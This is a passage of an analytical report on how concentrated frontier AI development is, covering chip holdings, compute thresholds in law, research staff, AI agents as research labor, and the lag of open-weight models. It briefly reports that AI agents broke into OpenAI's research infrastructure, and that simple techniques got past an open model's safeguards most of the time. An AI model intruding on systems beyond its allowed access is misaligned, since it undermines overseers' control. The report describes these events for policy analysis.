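These are the same five developers that had passed 5×10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. Their order is less certain than it appears in the table. Epoch AI could estimate how many chips OpenAI had because OpenAI disclosed the electrical power of its data centers, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Google and Meta own very large numbers of chips but do not publish how many their AI laboratories use, so either OpenAI or Google DeepMind may have had the most.

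The medians add up to about 6.1 million, which would give the five a 36% share of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million for the last quarter of 2025. The dates match, but the world total is probably incomplete, because it rose by only 0.5 million that quarter after rising by 3.9 million the quarter before. Epoch AI later put the number sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million.

Some of those chips were not yet running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were in operation and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, the total falls to about 12 million and their share rises to 51%. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably had less than half.

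The rest has many uses. About half of Google's machine learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which sells computing to other companies as well as access to Google's own models. Meta used about half of its capacity to choose the posts and advertisements that people see, according to mid-2025 estimates. Smaller language model developers use some of the remainder, as do companies that run open-weight models or build systems for biology, robotics and video.

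Of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, about 10 million were outside the five laboratories. A training run the size of Grok 4's needs about 193,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, so those 10 million could in theory have supported about 50 such runs at once. A global chip shortage therefore does not explain why so few organizations train frontier models.

An entrant would still have to divert the chips from their current uses, and a few companies own most of them. Epoch AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, and a newcomer with enough money could do the same. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent one data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another. OpenAI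 reportedly spent $16 billion on all its cloud computing in 2025.

The cloud companies may be the most likely entrants, because they would not have to rent computing capacity. Epoch AI does not know how much capacity Microsoft and Amazon devote to their own frontier models, but thinks it could be a lot. Chips alone are not enough, though. Meta has had them for years, and SpaceXAI now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

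Newcomers may also have less computing capacity left to use. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of world capacity and grow a third faster than the total. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

The December 2025 figures are already well out of date. By November 2026, SpaceXAI's largest site had a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what the whole company was using eleven months earlier.

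### The leading Chinese developers

Epoch AI's estimates of chip use leave out every Chinese developer, so the group of five includes only American companies. If five American companies held 71% of about 20 million H100-equivalents, everyone else in the world, including SpaceXAI and the smaller American cloud providers, had at most 5.8 million. That is a rough ceiling on what Chinese companies could own. It would leave room for a Chinese company with as many chips as Meta's laboratory, but it does not show that one exists. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad.

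The training estimates are more informative. The largest Chinese model on the mid-2025 list, Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, used 3.6×10^25 FLOP, and Grok 3 used about 13 times as much. ByteDance's only entry, Doubao-pro, used 2.5×10^25 FLOP, and Huawei's Pangu Ultra used 1.1×10^25. Stanford HAI also finds that American models use the most compute, but warns that the comparison is uncertain for recent years because American developers do not report how much they use.

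Money is another constraint. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though some of them, such as Alibaba, can draw on large profits from other businesses.

Chinese developers are much closer by number of notable models. In 2025 Alibaba had 11, DeepSeek four, ByteDance, Moonshot and Zhipu three each, and MiniMax two, so at least six Chinese companies release significant models regularly. Three had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, but none is known to have passed 10^26. An agreement among the developers with the largest known training runs could therefore leave out every Chinese developer.

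### How laws draw the line

Some governments now define the top layer in law, mainly by compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk (*Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). Its developer must assess and reduce the risks, test the model against attacks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

Twelve developers met the compute test in mid-2025, but the EU AI Act may not have covered all of them. Kumar and Manning note that the Act does not apply to models available only outside the EU, for example in China, and that it was unclear whether it covered video generators and models released before August 2025. If Aramco and the three Chinese companies did not offer their models in the EU, eight developers remained. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) names five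 companies whose general-purpose models come under the Act: Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral.

The number has probably risen since. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would soon pass the threshold, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and governments. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk for other reasons, and it mentions how autonomously the model works and how it uses tools.

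California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue tests.

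Estimates of how many companies these laws cover are low. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counted only three models above both of California's thresholds, from developers such as OpenAI and xAI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number at a handful. The five American laboratories in the capacity table are a reasonable guess at the companies covered at the end of 2026. Each had enough chips to complete a 10^26 run within a week if it used all of them, and each earns far more than $500 million or belongs to a company that does. The laws also count unreleased models, which public lists miss.

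The revenue test now seems to exclude few of the developers that pass the compute test. It will matter more as start-ups become able to afford training runs above 10^26 operations, since they would then count as frontier developers but have lighter duties than those that also pass the revenue test. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) predicts that the compute test will cover more developers over time. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes.

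Brookings reports that some worry companies will keep training compute just under 10^26 operations to avoid the law. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because estimates of training compute based on test scores are off by a factor of two on average. A developer that trains a very capable model efficiently could also fall outside California's definition without intending to.

New York opened its registration site on November 10, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company the law covers. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large frontier developers have until January 1, 2027 to register, so the state will soon know which companies believe they meet both tests.

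## How many people do the decisive work inside frontier developers?

A company decides whether to start a large training run, but its employees carry it out, and they can refuse, resign or take what they know to a rival. The leading companies now each employ thousands of people, probably only a minority of whom develop models. Some people in the industry think that far fewer than that do the decisive work.

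### Total staff and research staff

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. Both figures come from the company's filing to go public, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). They imply that the workforce doubled about every eight months.

OpenAI's numbers are less certain. Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026), a Reuters story from March, reports a staff of 4,500 and a plan to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. These figures came from two unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, and Reuters could not confirm them. OpenAI and Anthropic were both small until recently. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, apparently written in 2023, reports 770 employees at OpenAI and 300 at Anthropic.

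Comparing these companies with Google or Meta is harder. For Google, Epoch AI's database of staff counts uses the headcount of Google DeepMind, the main AI division. OpenAI's total includes support staff, but the equivalent staff at Google, and some of its AI researchers, may work outside that division. Meta has a similar problem because it also uses a lot of machine learning to choose posts and advertisements.

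*AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) explains how the database separates staff counts for whole companies from those for AI divisions, single roles and contractors. Even a count for a whole company can be ambiguous. OpenAI's figure of 52 for 2016 comes from a tax form that asks for everyone employed at any point in the year, so it would include people who left before the year ended.

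Companies also differ in what they outsource. In March 2026, xAI was advertising 27 jobs in human data, which includes tasks such as labeling training examples. Its competitors mostly hire outside firms for this work or keep the hiring less visible. A company that employs its own labelers will look larger than one that outsources the same work.

The counts also go out of date quickly. To estimate current staff at OpenAI or Anthropic, Epoch AI assumes that staff numbers have kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. At Anthropic's recent pace, a six-month-old count would miss almost 40% of the current staff.

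None of these totals shows how many people do research, but job advertisements offer a clue. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the leading companies' openings in early March by type of work. Research made up 12% of the openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Over the previous year, the share for sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its total, which implies roughly 700 openings, about 50 of them in research.

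A company's job openings may not reflect the mix of its current staff, and Denain and Hutcheson point out that one advertisement for a research engineer could lead to one hire, ten or none. If current staff had the same mix as the openings, Anthropic would have about 640 researchers and OpenAI about 315. Both numbers are probably too low, because the companies turned toward sales only recently and their earlier hires likely include a larger share of researchers. For example, if half of Anthropic's 940 employees at the end of 2024 were researchers, and 12% of the 4,360 it has added since, it would now have about 990 researchers. The one-half share is a guess, but the calculation shows how much the estimate depends on earlier hiring.

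The word "researcher" can also be defined broadly or narrowly. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's report on how its staff use AI, applies it to everyone in the research organization, including people who manage projects or maintain the computing infrastructure. A narrow definition would leave out the engineers who keep a training run going on tens of thousands of chips, though the run would fail without them.

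### Names on a model report

Some developers list the people who worked on a model in its technical report. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000 people, while DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3 lists about 200.

These lists do not show that Google needed fifteen times as many people to do the same job. Gemini is a family of models that handle text, images, sound and video, and Google builds them into products with very many users. The companies may also use different rules for whom to list. DeepSeek groups its contributors under research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance, so even the shorter list includes people who did not design or train the model.

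Such a list shows little about how much each person did. An engineer who spent a week on one test may appear beside the person who chose the network's design. The order of names doesn't help in the Gemini 2.5 report, where the first initials of the first twelve contributors spell "Gemini models". Google's report on the first Gemini models was more informative, because it separated leads and core contributors from people who were only partly involved.

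Contributor lists also leave out everyone whose earlier work made the model possible, such as the inventors of the transformer. DeepSeek could manage with about 200 people partly because other researchers had already published so much. Its list still gives a rough upper limit on the team needed to get fairly close to the leaders at that time. A leading team may need more people because it has to find out for itself which methods work.

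### How many people could build a frontier model?

The best-known estimate is from Naveen Rao, then an AI executive at the software company Databricks. He told The Verge's Command Line newsletter that fewer than 1,000 researchers were able to build frontier models. This was his judgment rather than a count, and it depends on what "able to build" means. Databricks sells AI services to businesses without such experts, so it stood to gain if people believed the experts were rare.

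Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to put the number lower still in August 2025, when a CNBC interviewer asked him how small the sought-after group was and what its members knew. He replied that companies were betting that a few remaining ideas would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that a "medium-sized handful of people" would find them (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). He was describing the hope behind the large pay offers.

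Altman's own estimate in the same interview was much higher. He thought OpenAI could find "many thousands" of suitable people, and that tens or hundreds of thousands worldwide were probably capable of the work. He had an interest in saying so, because Meta had been trying to hire his staff, sometimes with signing bonuses that he said were $100 million. If many people could do the work, Meta was overpaying for what he called "a few shiny names", and OpenAI could replace anyone who left.

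Other people in the industry benefit if talent seems scarce. Recruiters often earn a percentage of the salary of the person they place. An executive who has paid a very large sum for a researcher has to convince shareholders that a less expensive one would not have been good enough. Researchers also gain from that belief.

Rao and Altman may both be right if Rao meant people who could do the job now and Altman meant people who could learn it. Few people have experience with very large training runs, partly because few organizations carry them out. Altman's upper figure, hundreds of thousands, is similar to the number of publishing researchers in the world. But most of those researchers have never had more than a few chips to work with, and nobody has tested how many would succeed with a hundred thousand chips.

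High pay is weaker evidence of scarce talent than it appears. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on personnel, according to EconoTimes. A researcher who found a way to get the same results with 1% less computing would have saved the company about $89 million in those six months. A company could therefore have good reason to pay an enormous salary to someone only slightly better than many other candidates.

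Researchers also move often between the leading companies. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* says the companies hire from "the same small pool". In the summer of 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, to Anthropic. Four co-founders left the start-up Thinking Machines Lab within a year, and one of them, Lilian Weng, was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI. Adding up the experts at each company over several years would count such people more than once.

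This movement makes the group a little like the biologists at Asilomar, because many members have worked together and would probably hear what former colleagues were doing. It also spreads methods that companies try to keep secret. If one company stopped a line of research, the people who knew most about it could continue it at another.

Even if only 1,000 people could build a frontier model, a few of them could not prevent it by refusing. If a team needed 200 of them, a company could still build the model as long as 200 were willing and able to work together, so 801 would have to refuse. The number who must refuse depends on both the number of experts and the size of the smallest team that could do the work. A few people with rare skills could have more power to stop it, but only if nobody could replace them.

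### AI systems as research labor

All of these counts assume that people do the research. OpenAI also uses AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, for instance by writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI measured 3.1 hours of agent activity for every hour its research staff worked. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than the staff worked.

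The figure measures running time, not output. An agent may write in ten minutes what would take a person a day, or spend a night on an approach that fails. A thousand researchers with 3,100 agent-workdays a day could therefore produce more or less than 4,100 researchers would.

Another measure is what the agents' computation would cost at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. In mid-August, the median member of the research organization used more than $600 worth a day, and everyone in the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth. Even if the bottom half used nothing, the average would be at least $940 a day (40% × $600 + 10% × $7,000), so a minority of heavy users pulls the average well above the median.

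Epoch AI finds that this spending by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling about every month. Its estimate comes from breakpoint fits, which allow the growth rate to change partway through the period. This matters because spending has not grown steadily. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes OpenAI's chart of median spending as rising to about $150 a day by June, staying level into July and then climbing to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess about the later climb is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

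Spending cannot keep doubling every month for long, because $600 a day for each researcher would become about $2.5 million a day after a year. A better model can also raise spending suddenly because people find new uses for it, so a few months of growth after a release are a poor basis for a forecast.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, and these may be wrong about who led a project or overstate AI's role. A consistent bias would affect the 26% figure more than the direction of change, and the increase is probably too large for bias alone to explain.

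If the work that Claude led took no human time at all, and everything else took as long as before, the same staff could complete about 1.35 times as much:

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

At a share of 90%, they could complete ten times as much. Real gains will be smaller as long as people have to supervise or something other than labor limits the research.

In OpenAI's data, over half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Success rates rose between January and July, though OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out cases where the result was unclear.

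People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a model. The company sorted what agents write into six kinds of work: deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. All six grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of the total. That comparison probably understates the agents' part in planning, because it counts the amount of text they produce, and a plan can be much shorter than the code that carries it out.

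OpenAI thinks it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, the number of researchers at a company will be an even worse measure of how much research it can do.

### Fewer people, or more groups?

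AI agents could shrink the decisive group by letting a few researchers test ideas that once needed a large staff. OpenAI has seen early signs of this. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with technical problems saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts in a main channel for technical help also declined, apparently because researchers were asking agents instead. According to Axios, some researchers worry that they will lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of their work.

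OpenAI planned to hire thousands of people in the same year that its use of agents rose sharply, and Anthropic also kept growing. Much of the hiring is for sales, so a company's total staff could grow even if it needed fewer researchers per model.

Agents could also let more groups join in, because outsiders can buy access to many of the same models. The median level of use at OpenAI, $600 a day per researcher, would cost $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. Use at the 90th percentile would cost $1.75 million. In Allen and Taufer's figures, the median university spends $6.1 million a year on computing research, which would cover agent use for about 40 researchers at the lower rate or three at the higher one. Many start-ups could afford more.

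The Rundown AI, a newsletter, argues that other laboratories that buy access to agents would also have to develop effective ways of working with them, pay for repeated runs and provide human oversight. OpenAI estimates that monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing cost of the agents being monitored. Staff at the leading companies can also use models before they are released to the public.

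The larger obstacle is computing power for experiments. An agent can suggest a thousand changes to a training method, but somebody has to train models to find out which ones work. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* draws on press reports indicating that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments, rather than for final training runs and serving customers. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. The company links this to its use of agents but notes that its computing power had also grown a lot.

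So agents seem likely to let more people do useful machine learning research, while giving the companies with the most chips an even larger advantage in research that needs big experiments. A university group could use agents to find a better training method or adapt an open-weight model, but they wouldn't make up for the hundred thousand chips it lacks.

Smaller teams would make refusal by individual researchers less effective. If agents cut the team in the earlier example from 200 experts to 50, 951 of the 1,000 would have to refuse instead of 801. An employer could also give agents some of the tasks its staff had refused. If agents enabled less experienced people to join the team, the pool of 1,000 would also grow.

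### The people who control the computers

A handful of people can still stop the work if they control the computers. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had broken into its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and neither step required each researcher to agree.

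A narrower restriction had less effect on the total amount of work. On August 7, OpenAI required researchers to run its Astra model only in more secure environments, after early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the affected kinds of training fell by 59%. Use by other models rose 17%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. OpenAI's managers could decide which model researchers worked on, but the researchers found other uses for the chips as long as they were available.

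At Anthropic, very few people have formal control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, can choose the majority of the board. Other employees receive shares that let them vote on a few limited matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them remain, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

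Seven people could meet in one room, but they have strong reasons to continue. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic's business plan centers on building AI that improves AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own.

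## How soon can others match the leaders?

If a leading company stopped a line of research, another group would probably get there later. How long the leaders can delay a capability depends on the lag, which is the time another group takes to match them. A handful of companies with a ten-year lead over everyone else could decide by themselves what happened in that decade. With a three-month lead, they could delay very little for longer than three months, however few of them there were. On most tests, the best open-weight models are now three to seven months behind the best closed ones.

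### Two ways to measure a lag

Most estimates come from test scores. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent day on which the leading model was not clearly better than it. On average, that day was four months earlier.

Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the leaders depends on what counts as catching up. Because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have margins of error, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from randomly redrawn sets of test results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older leader if that model came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's score on the original index to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

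The gap in points supports the longer figure. It averaged eight points, and the leaders' best score has been rising by 14 points a year:

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

A lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders improve. Epoch AI finds that models that don't use extra computation to reason have improved by only six points a year. If the whole frontier had improved at that pace, the same eight-point gap would be a lag of 16 months. A lag can therefore shrink because the leaders have sped up, even if the followers are no closer in capability.

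The lag between open-weight models and the closed frontier changes from day to day. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. A new release can cut the lag abruptly. Louie reports in *GLM-5.2 Closes Most of the Open-Weight Gap in Ten Weeks* that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out ten weeks after GLM-5.1 and scored 51 on a widely used index, up from 40. An average over several months is more reliable than the figure for any one day.

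The lag is very different when measured by training compute. OpenAI used about 2.1×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. DeepSeek used about 9.7×10^24 FLOP for V4-Pro, released in April 2026, so after more than three years it still had not matched GPT-4's compute. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, trained with 5.8×10^24 FLOP, scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150.0 with perhaps eleven times as much compute.

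Compute is a fair measure of what a developer can train, but a poor measure of how soon it can match another developer. A follower can use results from the leader's experiments, and the follower's total does not include the compute used for those experiments.

### Current figures

Cybersecurity has one of the longest recent lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) compares models using a score that combines about fifteen tests. By that score, GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Most of the tests measure how well a model can build exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*.

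The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a similar lag in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill, and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks that a model has to plan and carry out from start to finish. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

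AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jumps that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. A partial answer for Mythos Preview came in September, when Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier and restricted it to trusted defenders, who used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

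Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and they do not claim that the two models are equally good. They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. This finding is easy to believe because AISI's testers had met little resistance from the open-weight models they tried.

The latest figure for general capability is Raschka's 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested GLM-5.2 when it was the leading open-weight model and found it about as capable overall as a closed model released six months before it, and about as good at cybersecurity as one released four months before. In Epoch AI's results, by contrast, the lag is longer for cybersecurity, so the choice of tests and models evidently affects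 the measured lag as much as the skill being tested does.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag behind the leaders at about 4.4 months, using data from METR, a group that measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

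| Source | What the tests cover | Date | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | January 2023–October 2025 | 3 months (average) |
| Epoch AI | General capability | January–May 2026 | 4 months (average), or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | General capability | June 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
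| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General capability | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |

In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extrapolated the gap between open and closed models on one popular index and found that it would reach zero on the date in the title. Dborin did not take the result very seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka published his figure of 93 days on 3 December 2026, though he used a different index. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that open-weight models can handle has been doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, the two would draw level in about eleven months.

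### Why the true gap may be larger

Epoch AI gives two reasons to think its estimate of the lag is too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. The leading companies also do not always release their best models, so outsiders compare the followers with models that are behind the true frontier. If a leader uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and a follower matches it four months after the release, the real lag is seven months. Followers may hold models back too, but the developer of an open-weight model gets little publicity or influence from it until the weights are released.

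Old tests can make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against measuring every model with one fixed set of tests, because each test belongs to a particular era. Once the leader scores 98% on a test, its score has almost no room to rise. A follower that scores 96% then looks nearly equal, even if the leader has learned to do things the test does not cover.

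Some of the most important abilities are also the hardest to test. AISI's longer simulated attacks showed a larger gap than its short tasks, which may mean that followers' models are worse at long tasks. But AISI ran fewer of the longer tests and considers them weaker evidence. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so the results don't show how either kind of model would perform against a well-protected target.

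Some of the errors make followers look further behind than they are. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underrated them slightly. Most of these figures also leave out followers that keep their weights private. Alibaba releases most of its models openly but keeps its best ones closed. Meta's closed Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, just below a model that Anthropic had released two months earlier. A developer with as many chips as Meta can be closer to the leaders than any open-weight model is.

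### How capability spreads

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with so much less computing power stay within months of the leaders. These companies can find better methods themselves, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the leaders' models. A method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, and many methods help both.

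Copying can start with a published paper, a conversation between researchers or a new employee. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough, because a company will put far more effort into a goal that someone else has already reached. Even if a follower learned every detail of a leading model on the day of its release, it would still need perhaps three months to train its own. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so they probably can't copy everything they need.

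Staff and papers carry knowledge both to and from the leading companies. Some researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, while others move from universities and smaller companies to the leaders. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The leaders also read the papers that smaller companies publish and can study any open-weight model.

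When a developer releases a model's weights, others can match that model immediately. Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Weights can also leak before their owner plans to release them. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online before releasing the weights, and somebody leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

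Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is the route that favors followers most. It needs little data. DeepSeek transferred some of the abilities of its R1 model to smaller models with 800,000 examples, about four billion tokens. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens that way.

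The results get worse as the student model gets smaller. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A student with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A student may also do well on the tests its developer cared about and badly on others. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but probably not by the full factor of ten. The leaders could make distillation less effective by keeping their best models private or offering them only to selected customers.

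The cost of reaching a given capability falls over time for everyone. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed about threefold a year, and the computing performance a dollar buys has grown about 49% a year since 2023. Together, these cut the cost by a factor of about 4.5 a year. At that rate, a capability that cost $100 million to train would cost $22 million a year later and $5 million after two years. Running the models also gets cheaper. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year or less earlier.

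This calculation assumes that the improvements reach everyone. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the same simplification in its model of how smaller developers catch up. It acknowledges that a leader may be able to keep its data and methods secret, which would slow the followers. They would still catch up eventually if some progress continued to spread.

### GPT-2, AlphaFold 2 and o1

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only the smallest of its four sizes, with 124 million weights. It feared that people would misuse the larger ones. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that staggered releases left time to study the smaller models first. OpenAI took nine months to release all four.

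That August, before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own version of the largest model, with 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI had described GPT-2's design in a paper, which gave them a good deal to work from. OpenAI also knew of other researchers who had built similar models, and some of them limited their releases. A team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington published its text generator, GROVER, in stages, and the company Hugging Face kept some of its models private. OpenAI's caution may have influenced these groups, but Gokaslan and Cohen's release still cut the delay for the largest model to about six months.

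DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, won a protein structure prediction contest in late 2020 with a system called AlphaFold 2. Outsiders knew the general outline of its design but not the exact architecture or the training methods. A small academic team still came close to reproducing it within seven months. On July 15, 2021, the team published its system, RoseTTAFold, and DeepMind published the full details of AlphaFold 2.

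"Close" needs some qualification. Epoch AI read the scores off a published chart, and on one measure of accuracy RoseTTAFold reached 80.3% to AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. Epoch AI also estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4×10^21 FLOP to train, about half as much as AlphaFold 2. That estimate implies a peak speed of about 30 trillion operations a second for each V100 chip. With the 125 trillion that Epoch AI uses for the same chip in its ImageGPT example, the result is about twice AlphaFold 2's 3×10^21:

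64 chips × 28 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25×10^14 × 0.3 ≈ 5.8×10^21 FLOP

So it is unclear which system needed more computing power. No one can tell how long the academics would have needed to close the remaining gap by themselves, either, because DeepMind revealed its methods the day they published.

OpenAI's o1 had faster and better-funded imitators. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview by Raschka's count. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took 4×10^24 FLOP and guesses that o1's took ten times as much. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored higher than o1 on Epoch AI's index.

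Both ends of the 130 days are uncertain. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, and Epoch AI reports a rumor that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of the announcement, long before it sold a reasoning model. A similar test score also did not make R1 equally useful. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used it for economically valuable work, which must be an exaggeration, though they consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

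### Ideas that start in smaller groups

Leaders also learn from smaller groups. How often they can do so depends partly on whether finding a good idea takes a large computer. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) collected 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for V3. For each one, he added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware.

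The totals vary enormously. The last column of the table below converts them into time on a single H100 running at 30% of its maximum speed.

| Innovation | Year | FLOP in the published experiments | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0×10^19 | 1.5 days |
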